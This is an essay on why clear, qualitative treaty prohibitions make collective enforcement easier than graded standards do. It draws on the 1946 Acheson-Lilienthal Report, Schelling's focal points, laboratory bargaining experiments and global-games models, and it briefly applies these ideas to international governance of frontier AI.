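# Clear thresholds and the political will to enforce international agreements

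## The enforcement problem and the 1946 argument for a clear prohibition

Enforcing an international agreement is up to the other parties, because no police force stands above states. If a government builds something it promised not to build, stopping it means other governments must accept lost trade from sanctions, damaged alliances or, in the worst case, a war. Most of them would be happy to leave that to somebody else. So an agreement can have excellent inspectors and still fail because no government acts on their findings. What makes several governments willing to accept these burdens once a breach has come to light, and does the way the rule is drawn make a difference?

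### From an act to a response

Responding to a forbidden act takes four steps, which discussions of enforcement often conflate. Somebody has to detect the act. Somebody has to classify it by deciding that the rule forbids it. Governments have to agree in public that it is a violation, so that each has heard the others commit themselves. Then they have to act. Detection is largely a technical matter of satellites, seals, meters and the rights of inspectors. The enforcement problem proper starts after detection and covers the other three steps.

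Uranium enrichment is a convenient example. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises its share, by a little for most power reactors and by a great deal for a bomb. One hypothetical treaty forbids any country to have an enrichment plant, while another lets every country enrich uranium, but only for peaceful purposes. Under each treaty, inspectors find a hall full of centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching.

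Under the first treaty, the plant is immediately recognizable as a violation because the treaty allows none. Under the second, finding a plant does little to establish a violation, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Someone has to ask how far the country enriches its uranium, how much it stores, and whether it has reactors that could use it. The accused government will have an answer to each question, and a foreign ministry that would rather not get involved can accept those answers as good enough.

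The ban on plants is a *qualitative line*, a limit between kinds of act, in this case between having no plants and having any. The peaceful-purposes rule works as a *graded standard*, under which conduct is acceptable by degree and someone must judge how much is too much. As written, the rule concerns purpose, not amounts, but nobody can inspect a purpose, so in practice governments infer it from amounts. A cap, such as no enrichment above 5 percent, is harder to classify because it is precise but still a point on a scale, where 4 percent and 6 percent look much the same.

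An *unambiguous violation* is an act that no one who knows the facts can plausibly describe as permitted. Even under the ban on plants, the accused government can dispute the facts by claiming that the hall makes something else or that the photographs are fakes, but it cannot admit to the plant and defend it as lawful. A clear rule narrows the dispute to the facts, though sometimes that still leaves much to argue about.

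Enforcement also requires a response. A *collective response is* action against a violator by several states that each accept losses and rely on the others to act. *Political will* is a government's readiness to accept those losses. A government can be convinced that a violation has occurred and still lack political will. It may expect the others to stay out, in which case its sanctions would hurt its own exporters and achieve nothing. Or it may expect the others to act, in which case it can *free-ride*, benefiting from their response without sharing the losses. Neither calculation depends directly on what the treaty says, so it isn't obvious that a clearer rule would help.

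### The argument of 1946

In the first months of the nuclear age, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), made an unusually full case for a clear prohibition. The US Secretary of State had set up a committee on atomic energy in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary. A board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. The government released the report under its official title, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), as a basis for public discussion and explicitly not as a statement of policy.

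Barnard and colleagues recount that the consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would work, but gave up. A treaty might let nations run plutonium reactors, then called piles, for heat and power but forbid them to put the plutonium into bombs. The same plant could serve either purpose. The consultants concluded that no inspection could give reasonable security against diversion, and that such a prohibition would encourage secret evasion because rival nations would be carrying out the dangerous activity themselves.

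Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium and operate the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Nations would lose the legal right to run these themselves. The ban would cover uranium itself, so that for nations "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". A new mine opened by anyone other than the Authority would be an immediate "red light", without anyone having to wait to see how the ore was used.

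The argument makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that it is easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to work out whether a lawful operation serves an unlawful end. The consultants thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was so vast, and involved so many difficult undertakings, that no one could hide it, though they conceded that camouflage or a remote site could make any single operation much harder to find.

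The other claim is about classification, and it holds even if the optimism about detection was misplaced. Barnard and colleagues wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Once the Authority learns of a mine, whether by geological survey or by luck, it does not have to establish what the mine is for. This claim matters more for the enforcement problem because it removes the stage at which the accused government can explain itself.

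The consultants also wanted danger signals that would come early enough for other nations to act, and mining is about the earliest step in making a bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that even a nation that seized the Authority's own plants would need a year or more to produce enough atomic weapons to affect the outcome of a war. By that estimate, other governments would have at least a year to decide what to do.

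### Where the line blurs

Barnard and colleagues considered giving the Authority a monopoly on everything to do with atomic energy, which would have drawn a very clear line. They rejected this because they thought a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and its restrictions might in time erode the support the scheme depended on. So they had to divide the field into dangerous activities, which only the Authority could carry out, and safe ones, which they would leave to nations and private firms.

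The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were therefore on the forbidden side. The ban on national enrichment plants is thus close to something the report proposed. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research counted as safe, as did small research reactors.

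The consultants considered large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, to be a "more marginal" case. These would run on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium adulterated so that it would not readily make an explosive. The consultants still classed them as safe given a minimum of supervision, reasoning that a nation diverting the fuel would have to take spectacular and difficult steps and might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But this classification depended on the weapons science of 1946, and they admitted that new methods might one day make denatured material usable in bombs.

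The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that the distinction between safe and dangerous activities could be useful "without being completely sharp or fixed for all time". It listed drawing the line "near the middle of the spectrum of activities", and redrawing it as new knowledge required, among the most difficult problems in writing a charter for the Authority.

The scheme still depended partly on quantities, a difficulty the 1946 report mentions only in passing. A research reactor counted as safe only below a prescribed power level, and small amounts of material did not count as dangerous. If a government ran its licensed reactor somewhat above that level, the other governments would again be arguing about how much was too much. The scheme therefore had a core of flat prohibitions (no mine, no enrichment plant, no plutonium reactor) with graded rules around it. This limits the argument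 for a clear prohibition more than it refutes it, because a government that wanted bombs would sooner or later need something from the core, either ore of its own or a plant to purify what it had diverted. But a government content to exceed the graded limits slightly for years might never commit a clear violation.

### A signal is not yet a response

The consultants said surprisingly little about what other nations would do in response to a danger signal. They described a plutonium pile in national hands as a signal "calling for action of a preventative character by an international agency", but such action might not follow. Barnard and colleagues came closest to a theory of political will in a single sentence, where they cited "the psychological factors in public opinion" and judged it of the utmost importance to fix danger signals that are "clear, simple, and vivid". This is plausible,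 since sanctions and wars need public support in many countries, and a seized plant is easier to explain to voters than a discrepancy in the accounts. But they offered no evidence for it and did not explain how alarm within each country would lead several countries to a joint decision.

Their fallback plan suggests they weren't counting on one. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across many countries, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, others would have similar facilities on theirs. An international guard at the plants could be "little more than a token". Barnard and colleagues wrote that the warning would leave the United States time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

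This is self-help, in which each threatened state arms itself without relying on anyone else. It requires much less of governments than a collective response does, but it would also end the agreement. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, wanted something firmer. Time's *Faces to the Sun* records his call for "condign punishments" that no great power could veto.

The 1946 argument therefore gives good reasons to expect that a ban on the operation itself will produce a clearer signal than a ban on its misuse. Governments may well act more readily on a clear signal than on an unclear one, but that is a separate claim, and it needs evidence about how governments behave, which facts about uranium cannot supply.

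### An international monopoly over frontier AI

The great powers never adopted the 1946 plan, but scholars have revived it as a possible model for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) classify ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules (professional bodies and firms, states, or international organisations) and by whether enforcement targets the technology's development, spread or use. They think only four arrangements are potentially viable for states' military programmes. One is hegemony, in which whoever gets far enough ahead dominates the rest, and it requires no agreement. The other three are a non-proliferation club, verified limits on national programmes, and an international monopoly, and each would produce a different kind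 of violation.

In a non-proliferation club, called "NPT+" after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and deny it to all other countries, which receive some share of the benefits in return. The same AI training run would be lawful in one country and a violation in another. The club has the best historical precedent, and the few powers that keep the technology avoid intrusive inspection.

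Verified limits would apply to the leading powers too. National AI programmes would continue up to some cap, and other states or an international agency would check that they stayed below it. Inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden forms of the same activity, much as they would have had to with national plutonium piles. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that timely detection is more likely to fail when rules draw fine distinctions between kinds of conduct. They expect a flat ban on easily identified classes of computing, such as everything above a set amount of computing power, to reveal violations sooner than a rule about acceptable uses would. They also find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They don't count the Biological Weapons Convention because, they argue, its signatories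 gave up little, since nuclear weapons did the same job better.

Emery-Xu and colleagues define an international monopoly broadly, as one in which a single actor keeps exclusive control of a dangerous technology and deters others from entering, whether by design or by accident. For questions of enforcement, it is more useful to define an *international monopoly* narrowly, as an arrangement in which only one international body may carry out the dangerous activity and any national effort is illegal. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rivals might stay out simply because the monopolist's lead was too large to close, even without a threat of punishment. Such a monopoly might never need a collective response, but a country that tried to catch up would not be breaking any rule. Only a monopoly backed by a legal ban provides the signal proposed in 1946, under which the mere existence of a national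 programme is a violation.

For similar reasons, they expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than verified limits would, since nobody would have to supervise national training runs and decide which ones the rules allow. A monopoly would probably still have to track advanced chips. States would also give up some sovereignty, and one state or bloc might capture the body and shut the others out. They conclude it is too soon to tell which of the three arrangements is most feasible.

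They require any verification scheme to leave states confident that they *could* disrupt a forbidden programme in time, but a government can have that ability and still not act. States often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and whoever cheats today can expect retaliation later. AI may weaken this reason for keeping promises. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that with a sufficiently powerful technology, a single successful violation could make later retaliation impossible. Governments would then have to accept the burden of responding early, quite possibly before the forbidden programme had harmed anyone.

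## How a limit comes to stand out: Schelling's focal points and qualitative lines

The consultants of 1946 wanted danger signals that were clear, simple and vivid, but they did not explain what would make several governments recognize the same signal. The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He began with simple puzzles, then applied their logic to gas and nuclear weapons.

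### Meeting without a message

Schelling asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City on a certain day if neither person had been told the place or time and they could not contact each other. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. He thought they might have chosen the station because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

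When two people want to meet in a city but can't communicate, each wants to go wherever the other goes, so thinking harder about their own preferences doesn't help. They can coordinate only if some place is so conspicuous that each can be confident the other will think of it and expect to be met there. A railway station can be such a place, even though it is no better for meeting than a hundred other spots in the city. A *focal point* is an outcome that people converge on without agreeing to it, because each expects the others to notice it.

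Schelling's other puzzles gave similar results. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to tick the same square as a partner in a grid of sixteen, 24 out of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. Two of these respondents would match at least one time in three, compared with one time in sixteen if they had ticked at random.

A conspicuous feature does little to help people coordinate if there are several like it. Schelling gave people maps and asked them to imagine they had parachuted into the area and had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

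In these puzzles everybody wants the same thing. Schelling also tried variants in which the players' interests partly conflicted. In one, A and B again had to match on heads or tails to win anything, but heads paid A $3 and B $2, while tails paid A $2 and B $3. Although B would rather match on tails, 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose heads, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. If B expects A to choose heads, B does best to choose heads too, since $2 is better than nothing. Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged player often accepts the obvious outcome simply because the other player expects it.

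He considered this result substantially better than chance, but his counts also show that the disagreement made matching less likely. Two people drawn at random from those who played for equal prizes would match about 75 percent of the time. With unequal prizes, a random A and a random B would match about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. The samples are too small to be strong evidence, but later laboratory experiments found the same effect.

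A stronger cue worked better in a game where three players, called A, B and C, each wrote down those letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first won $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order gives C the smallest prize, yet 14 of the 16 people in C's position wrote it, along with 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, a randomly chosen trio would all write alphabetical order a little over half the time, whereas three players writing at random would agree on an order only one time in 36.

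### Rivers and gas

One of Schelling's puzzles was military. Two commanders who cannot communicate each want to occupy as much of a map as they can without a fight. If their lines overlap, their troops clash, and a gap between the lines is just as dangerous. Most respondents, on both sides, drew their line along the river. A road would have served equally well in principle, but the map had several, and neither commander could know which one the other had in mind.

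Schelling argued that the same thing happens when people can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there. If he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep sliding, because nothing distinguishes 49 from 48. The argument for stopping at an obvious place may be no stronger than "If not here, where?", but a negotiator can't make even that argument for a less obvious place.

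Enemies in a limited war have a similar problem. Each would rather fight within limits than without them, but they can hardly negotiate the limits, so they have to find them in the circumstances. In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, for example, American bombers did not cross the Yalu River on the Chinese border, and neither side used any nuclear weapons.

Schelling's clearest example is poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. To permit some gas, they would have had to agree on how much and where. No quantity stands out, since a thousand shells is no more obvious a limit than nine hundred. An army that used gas in open country would leave its enemy wondering whether a town was next. If the rule allowed gas only against soldiers, a cloud that drifted over a village might be a violation or a misjudgment of the wind. If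 only defenders could use gas, both armies would often claim to be defending.

Schelling mentions other possible limits, such as allowing gas only in projectiles or only after a warning. He grants that some might have made sense, and that many might have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other had in mind, and one wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

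"No gas" requires none of this guesswork. The permitted amount is zero, so the first gas shell breaks the rule, regardless of place or target. A government could still argue about whether tear gas or smoke counts as gas, but the parties can settle that definition in advance, whereas a rule allowing some gas would raise new questions with every attack.

Schelling returned to the example in *Arms and Influence* (1966), long extracts of which appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He doubted that the restraint was due only to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war and which all the European participants had signed. In his view, the Protocol gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to, and the threat of gas in return made them keep it.

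Fear of retaliation gave the armies a reason to want a limit, while the idea of a focal point explains why the limit they kept was zero. Schelling wrote that the restraint in Korea and the non-use of gas were more persuasive than all his reasoning on whether limits are likely to hold. His reasoning, he said, could only help people see where to look for terms. A harsher assessment in Military Strategy Magazine objects that his model assumes rational parties who would rather settle than lose too much. A government that will accept any loss to get what it wants has no reason to look for a limit.

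### The properties of a line that stands out

A *salient threshold* is a limit that stands out from its alternatives, so that everyone expects everyone else to treat it as the limit. Schelling's cases share five properties: discreteness, visibility, simplicity, precedent and the lack of a next stopping place. He did not draw up a list of what makes a limit salient himself.

A discrete limit is a qualitative line because it separates kinds of act. The United States gave French forces in Indochina equipment but no troops. Schelling thought it could have added air support and still have been seen to observe a limit, since everyone can tell aircraft from infantry, but that if it had sent a few ground troops, nobody would have believed that no more would follow. A limit is visible when crossing it is an overt act and each side knows the other has noticed. The shore of an island is a good limit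 for this reason, because nobody crosses a strait gradually.

Simplicity matters most when the parties communicate mainly through actions, because actions cannot convey detailed terms. Precedent helps because people look to what happened last time and expect others to do the same. Schelling observed that negotiators often lose the will to keep bargaining when they have a dramatic earlier settlement as a precedent.

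The last property is that there is no other obvious place to stop beyond the line. Schelling used this to explain why the Soviet border was important. If Western troops had crossed it, there would have been no second line inside the country where both sides could expect them to stop, so a Soviet government that tolerated the crossing would have seemed to accept a gradually expanding war. On a scale, every point has another just beyond it. This makes salami tactics possible, in which each advance is too small to provoke a response.

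Added detail can also obscure a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to share a tax of $25 without communicating. Most respondents, on both sides, divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split. Schelling concluded that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by finding multiple definitions for every term. A government accused of breaking a treaty can do the same, and a graded standard gives it far more terms to redefine.

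### Why an arbitrary line can work

None of these properties depends on whether the line is in the right place. The 38th parallel became a natural place for the armies in Korea to stop, though it has no military merit as a line of latitude. Schelling wrote, in a passage that Isegoria quotes, that such lines are merely lines on a map, "but they are on everybody's map". A line like this works if each side expects the other to stop there, even if neither believes the line is fair or sensible.

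Schelling applied this argument to nuclear weapons in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, and returned to nuclear restraint in his Nobel lecture. By 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons small enough for battlefield use, and some strategists argued that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference had largely disappeared, but he thought this didn't matter, because the distinction rested on a shared expectation that nuclear weapons were different. In his view, a limit's authority "is in the expectations themselves".

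Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, specifying size, targets, warning and anything else in as much detail as they like. They win a prize only if all of them write the same limit. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and all-or-none would match others, while those who wrote anything more refined would match few or none. He reported no counts to support this, but it is plausible because a refined limit has many more close variants than a total ban.

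An arbitrary line may favor one side or burden both for no good reason, and the parties may have to accept this because they have no other line in common. It is also fragile. Schelling warned that a single use of nuclear weapons in a limited war could discredit the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons for all later wars, since little besides past restraint supported the expectation that states would observe it.

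### Focal points in the laboratory

Economists have since tested Schelling's informal results in controlled experiments. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) used pure coordination games, in which the payoff is the same whichever option players match on and the options differ only in their labels. A review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), reports that later experiments widely replicated and extended the early results, and that people find focal points in such games easily.

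Agreement is harder when the players want different things. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Mehta and colleagues dealt two players four cards each from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worthless. The players had to pool their aces, and each wrote down how much of the £10 they demanded. If the two demands came to more than £10, neither player got anything. A player with one ace was as necessary as a player with three, so how the aces were dealt should not have affected the bargaining.

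The deal of the aces still affected what players demanded. When both players held two aces, 95 percent of them demanded £5. When one held three and the other held one, only about half on each side did. A third of those with one ace asked for just £2.50, as if they had contributed a quarter of the value. Those with three aces were more cautious, and only 12 percent asked for £7.50, while 24 percent asked for £6. The uneven deal made a second division seem plausible, so it was harder to guess what the other player would demand.

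Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that very little disagreement is enough to upset coordination. In one of their games, two players chose between options labeled X and Y and earned money only if they matched. The label X stood out. In the baseline, both players earned $5 whichever option they matched on. In the other versions, one player earned $5 and the other earned more, and the option they matched on determined who got more. Isoni and colleagues report the results, including how likely two randomly drawn players were to match.

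| Payoffs when the players match | Share choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Players who tossed coins would match half the time, but when the two players' payoffs differed by ten cents, people matched distinctly less often than that. In that version, the players whom X favored were less likely to choose it than the other players were. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them better. Both patterns lead to mismatches. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead about each other, or sometimes think as a team, and do not reach the settled expectations that Schelling described.

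Crawford and colleagues conclude in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that even minute differences in payoff greatly weaken the effect of conspicuous labels. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that when both players earned the same, people matched on the salient label more often as the stakes rose, but that higher stakes made no difference when the payoffs differed.

Later work qualifies this picture without reversing it. Crawford's players chose between ready-made distributions of money. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) instead had each player claim valuable objects from a common stock, a situation closer to that of Schelling's commanders. Cues linking certain objects to certain players were powerful focal points, even though they had no bearing on payoffs. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining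 games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) also found that players were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, although players favored by the layout sometimes declined the advantage.

When the payoffs in a game like Crawford's become unequal, one player ends up better off than the other, and the players also have a conflict of interest because they now prefer different outcomes. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated these effects using the example of a couple who must meet at one of two pizzerias. The wife will enjoy her meal more than the husband at either place, but neither of them minds which place it is. In games with this structure, inequality did not stop people from using the conspicuous label. The main barrier to using it was conflict of interest. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) found that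 hiding the other side's payoffs did little to remove that barrier.

A treaty prohibition can burden some countries more than others and still serve as a common reference point, provided the governments do not each prefer a different line. A bigger difference from the laboratory is that governments can talk. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues review, players with conflicting interests settled on one player's favorite outcome in 19 percent of cases when neither could communicate, and in 96 percent when that player could send a single non-binding message. After a treaty violation, though, many governments speak at once, and they may not all propose the same thing.

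### Restraint between enemies, punishment by others

Schelling's wartime lines mainly coordinate restraint. Each army holds back as long as the other does, and if one side uses gas, the other has both the motive and the means to respond. In *Arms and Influence*, he described the understanding on gas as enforceable only by the threat of reciprocal use. Enforcing a treaty among many states, by contrast, usually requires governments the violator has not attacked to accept losses, and a country that trades heavily with the violator has different interests from one that fears it.

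A clear line gives less guidance to the governments that must enforce it than to an army that must observe it. An army that observes "no gas" knows that it must fire none. Governments that agree that a state has crossed a line still have to decide which sanctions to impose, for how long and at whose expense, and "some sanctions" is as open-ended as "some gas". Doing nothing may be the only response simple enough to be a focal point. A treaty could reduce this difficulty by naming the penalty in advance.

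An even more basic difference is in the incentives. Players in Schelling's games lose if their choices don't match, so neither can gain by outsmarting the other. But a government that correctly expects others to impose sanctions can still free-ride, even if everyone agrees where the line is.

Schelling did discuss joint action against an offender, but only in a few lines. He suggested that people will join a revolt if they see a signal so clear that each is sure the others see it too, because large numbers protect everyone who takes part. He also argued that an old gang leader has power because each member expects the others to help punish anyone who disobeys. A gang member who refuses to help has reason to fear the rest, which is rarely true of a government that declines to join in sanctions. Schelling did not work out when such expectations would hold, and later theorists studied that question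 with formal models.

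## How a shared line can turn separate reactions into a joint response

Schelling's gang leader has power because each member expects the others to help punish disobedience. Many people living under an abusive ruler, by contrast, would resist if enough others did, but nobody wants to resist alone. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) used game theory to work out when such people manage to act together. His answer also applies, with some changes, to states that have to enforce a treaty.

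### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Suppose a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. The ruler falls if both groups resist, but a group that resists alone loses and suffers for having tried. The ruler then seizes land from the first group. If the second group also sees the seizure as an abuse, the two can resist together and win. But if the second group thinks it is a lawful penalty for unpaid taxes, the first group is alone and will probably give in. The ruler can do the same to the second group the next year.

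Both groups may hate abuses of power and be willing to fight them, but they disagree about what counts as an abuse. The ruler is safe as long as no single act looks like an abuse to both.

A shared line removes that safety. Suppose it is *common knowledge* that the ruler may take no land without a court's judgment, meaning that everyone knows the rule, knows that the others know it, and so on. If soldiers come without a judgment, each group can expect the other to see a violation and resist. The first group doesn't have to persuade the second that the seizure is unfair. The ruler can work this out too, and so has a reason not to send the soldiers. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because officials respect them out of self-interest.

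Agreeing on the line is the hard part. Weingast treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen wants to act if the others will, but he adds that citizens' differences make it hard for them to solve the problem on their own. Landowners, for example, would put violations of property rights first on the list of forbidden acts, while a religious minority would start with restrictions on worship. Similar conflicts of interest also disrupted coordination in the focal-point experiments.

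Weingast applies the model to pacts between elites, which are one way to settle such a dispute, and to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. After James II fled, Parliament drew up a Declaration of Rights that forbade the Crown, among other things, to raise money or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Both lines are qualitative because they depend on whether Parliament consented, not on the size of the tax or the army.

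### From citizens to states

The main idea still holds if we replace the citizens with governments and the ruler with a treaty violator. A government that breaks a treaty is safer if the others can't agree on whether it has done so. But the analogy is weaker in some respects and stronger in others.

Citizens can bring down a ruler by withdrawing the support the ruler needs to stay in power. But a government that violates a treaty usually gets its support at home. Other governments can hurt it by cutting off trade, loans and technology, but even if they all take part, it may not change its policy.

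Citizens also have a better reason than states to help each other, because a group that stands by today may be the next victim, while a close ally of the violating state may never expect to be one. States are also so unequal that one large trading partner can undo the sanctions of many small ones by not joining them.

But unlike the subjects of a repressive ruler, governments can meet openly, hear from the same inspectors and write down the line years before anyone crosses it, so a treaty is more like a pact between elites than a spontaneous revolt.

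In Weingast's model, citizens fail to act together when they disagree about what is forbidden. Governments can fail to act together even when they fully agree on the rule, if the rule concerns an amount and each government measures that amount for itself.

### Why private judgments of degree undermine joint action

In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical norm that governments should impose sanctions on any regime that kills more than 1 percent of its civilians. France and the United States each estimate the deaths separately, and neither wants to impose sanctions alone. Suppose the American estimate is exactly 1 percent. The French estimate is about as likely to be below that as above it, so the United States has to assume there is only about a 50 percent chance that France will join.

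Whether a country will impose sanctions when there is a 50% chance that the other will too depends on the payoffs. In one of their examples, each country gets 4 if both impose sanctions and 4 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. With a 50% chance that the other country acts, the United States would get 2 on average from imposing sanctions and 3 from staying out, so it stays out.

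The confidence a country needs before acting equals the loss from acting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to join. Here that is 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds. The United States will therefore ignore the norm at 1 percent and slightly above it, until its own estimate is high enough to make it two-thirds sure that France will act.

This small deviation grows with each round of reasoning. Suppose each estimate can be off by up to 0.1 percentage points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. On the model's assumptions, a country reaches two-thirds confidence only when its estimate is about 1.04 percent. If both countries move their cut-off there, a country with an estimate of 1.04 percent is back at even odds, and it does better to wait for about 1.07 percent. Each further round raises the cut-off by the same amount, until neither country would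 impose sanctions at any level. More accurate estimates make the steps smaller, but they don't stop the cut-off from rising.

If a country needs less than even odds, the cut-off moves the other way until both countries impose sanctions regardless of how many people died. Hoffman and colleagues also ran computer simulations in which strategies that earned more became more common. The average cut-off moved steadily until everyone always punished or nobody ever did.

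Their argument adapts the theory of *global games*, in which players receive slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs. Coordination games normally have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), the theory's founding paper, shows that in games with two players and two actions, a tiny error in each player's private information can leave only one equilibrium. The players then reach the risk-dominant outcome. In a symmetric game, this means both choose the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

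A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a simple case in which two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays *x* if both invest and *x* − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays nothing. Someone who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not expects *x* − ½ from investing, so the cut-off for investing is one half. If *x* is 0.4, both would gain by investing together, and they could do so if the exact value were common knowledge, but they don't when each has slightly inaccurate private information about it.

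This result is fairly robust. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends it to any number of players and actions, although which outcome survives can then depend on fine details of the errors. According to *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, the errors need not take the form that the early models assumed, as long as nobody can perfectly distinguish situations that are arbitrarily close together. Governments measuring a quantity through their own intelligence services surely meet this condition.

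### Why a difference in kind is easier to act on

Now suppose the norm forbids any use of chemical weapons, and each country sends its own surveyors, who either find residue or don't. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, a violation has occurred in one case out of five and each survey is wrong 5 percent of the time. If one country finds residue, the chance that the other found it too is 79 percent, but if it finds none, that chance is only about 6 percent. Two-thirds confidence is enough to justify sanctions, so each country does best to impose them when it finds residue and to stay out when it doesn't. Neither result leaves a country near even odds about what the other found, so the norm doesn't unravel.

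Whether a cut-off can hold depends on how large the gap between possible readings is compared with the measurement error. Hoffman and colleagues tried a scale with ten levels of harm on which each reading could be off by one level. A cut-off could hold if the countries needed a confidence of between one-third and two-thirds. With a hundred levels and errors of up to ten, that range shrank to between 10/21 and 11/21. So a rule with a few widely separated grades can work nearly as well as a ban, provided errors rarely push a reading from one grade into the next.

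Having governments report only "above" or "below" doesn't help, because each still knows its own exact figure, and one whose figure is barely above the limit has reason to expect that others have figures below it. Letting governments vary the size of their sanctions doesn't help much either. When Hoffman and colleagues allowed this, cut-offs still failed except under special payoffs.

Making the measurement public does help. If France and the United States could commit to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations, they could enforce the 1 percent rule. Hoffman and colleagues compare this to a large digital thermometer that everyone in a square can see, which would let students follow a norm of wearing flip-flops only above a certain temperature. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, similarly note that public information can act as a coordination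 device, making more than one equilibrium possible again. A numerical limit in a treaty can therefore work, but it needs an inspectorate whose figure all the parties accept. An outright ban may depend less on such an inspectorate.

A simpler explanation for categorical norms is that people notice, remember and communicate categories more easily. Hoffman and colleagues agree that this plays a part but doubt that it explains why categories persist when the stakes are high and the parties deliberate carefully. Unlike the simpler explanation, their theory predicts that categories should matter most when enforcement requires several parties. An agency that can act alone should be able to enforce a numerical limit, and the US Environmental Protection Agency does sue companies that exceed numerical pollution limits.

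The model makes the ban easier to enforce by giving each country a clear yes or no about whether a forbidden act occurred, but real evidence comes in degrees. One intelligence service may be 90 percent sure that a building holds centrifuges and another only 60 percent. If each government privately decides whether the evidence is strong enough, the required level of certainty becomes a graded standard of its own, and the joint response can unravel in the same way. A clear rule settles what the facts would mean, but governments still need a shared way to establish them.

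### A worked example with ten states

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose ten states must each decide whether to respond to a violation. Responding lowers a state's payoff by 3. If at least seven respond, the response succeeds and each responder also gets a benefit of *b*. If fewer respond, the responders get no benefit. A state that abstains gets 0 either way.

The first case is a graded breach. The calculation assumes that the ten states are alike and that each sees the size of the breach with a small private error, drawn independently from the same distribution. Before the states get their readings, breaches of similar size are about equally likely. The states choose at the same moment without talking, and each plans to respond if its reading is above the same cut-off. For now, the benefit *b* does not depend on the size of the breach.

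A state whose reading falls exactly on the cut-off needs at least six of the other nine states to have higher readings if it is to succeed. It knows its own reading but has no idea where this ranks among the ten, so the number of states above it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Four of these ten numbers (6, 7, 8 and 9) are enough, so the chance of success is 0.4. Hoffman and colleagues prove the general result that, with *n* states, each possible number of other responders has a probability of 1/*n*.

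For this state, responding is worth 0.4*b* − 3 on average, which is negative unless *b* is at least 7.5. If *b* is lower, states near the cut-off don't respond, the others anticipate this, and the cut-off rises as it did with two countries.

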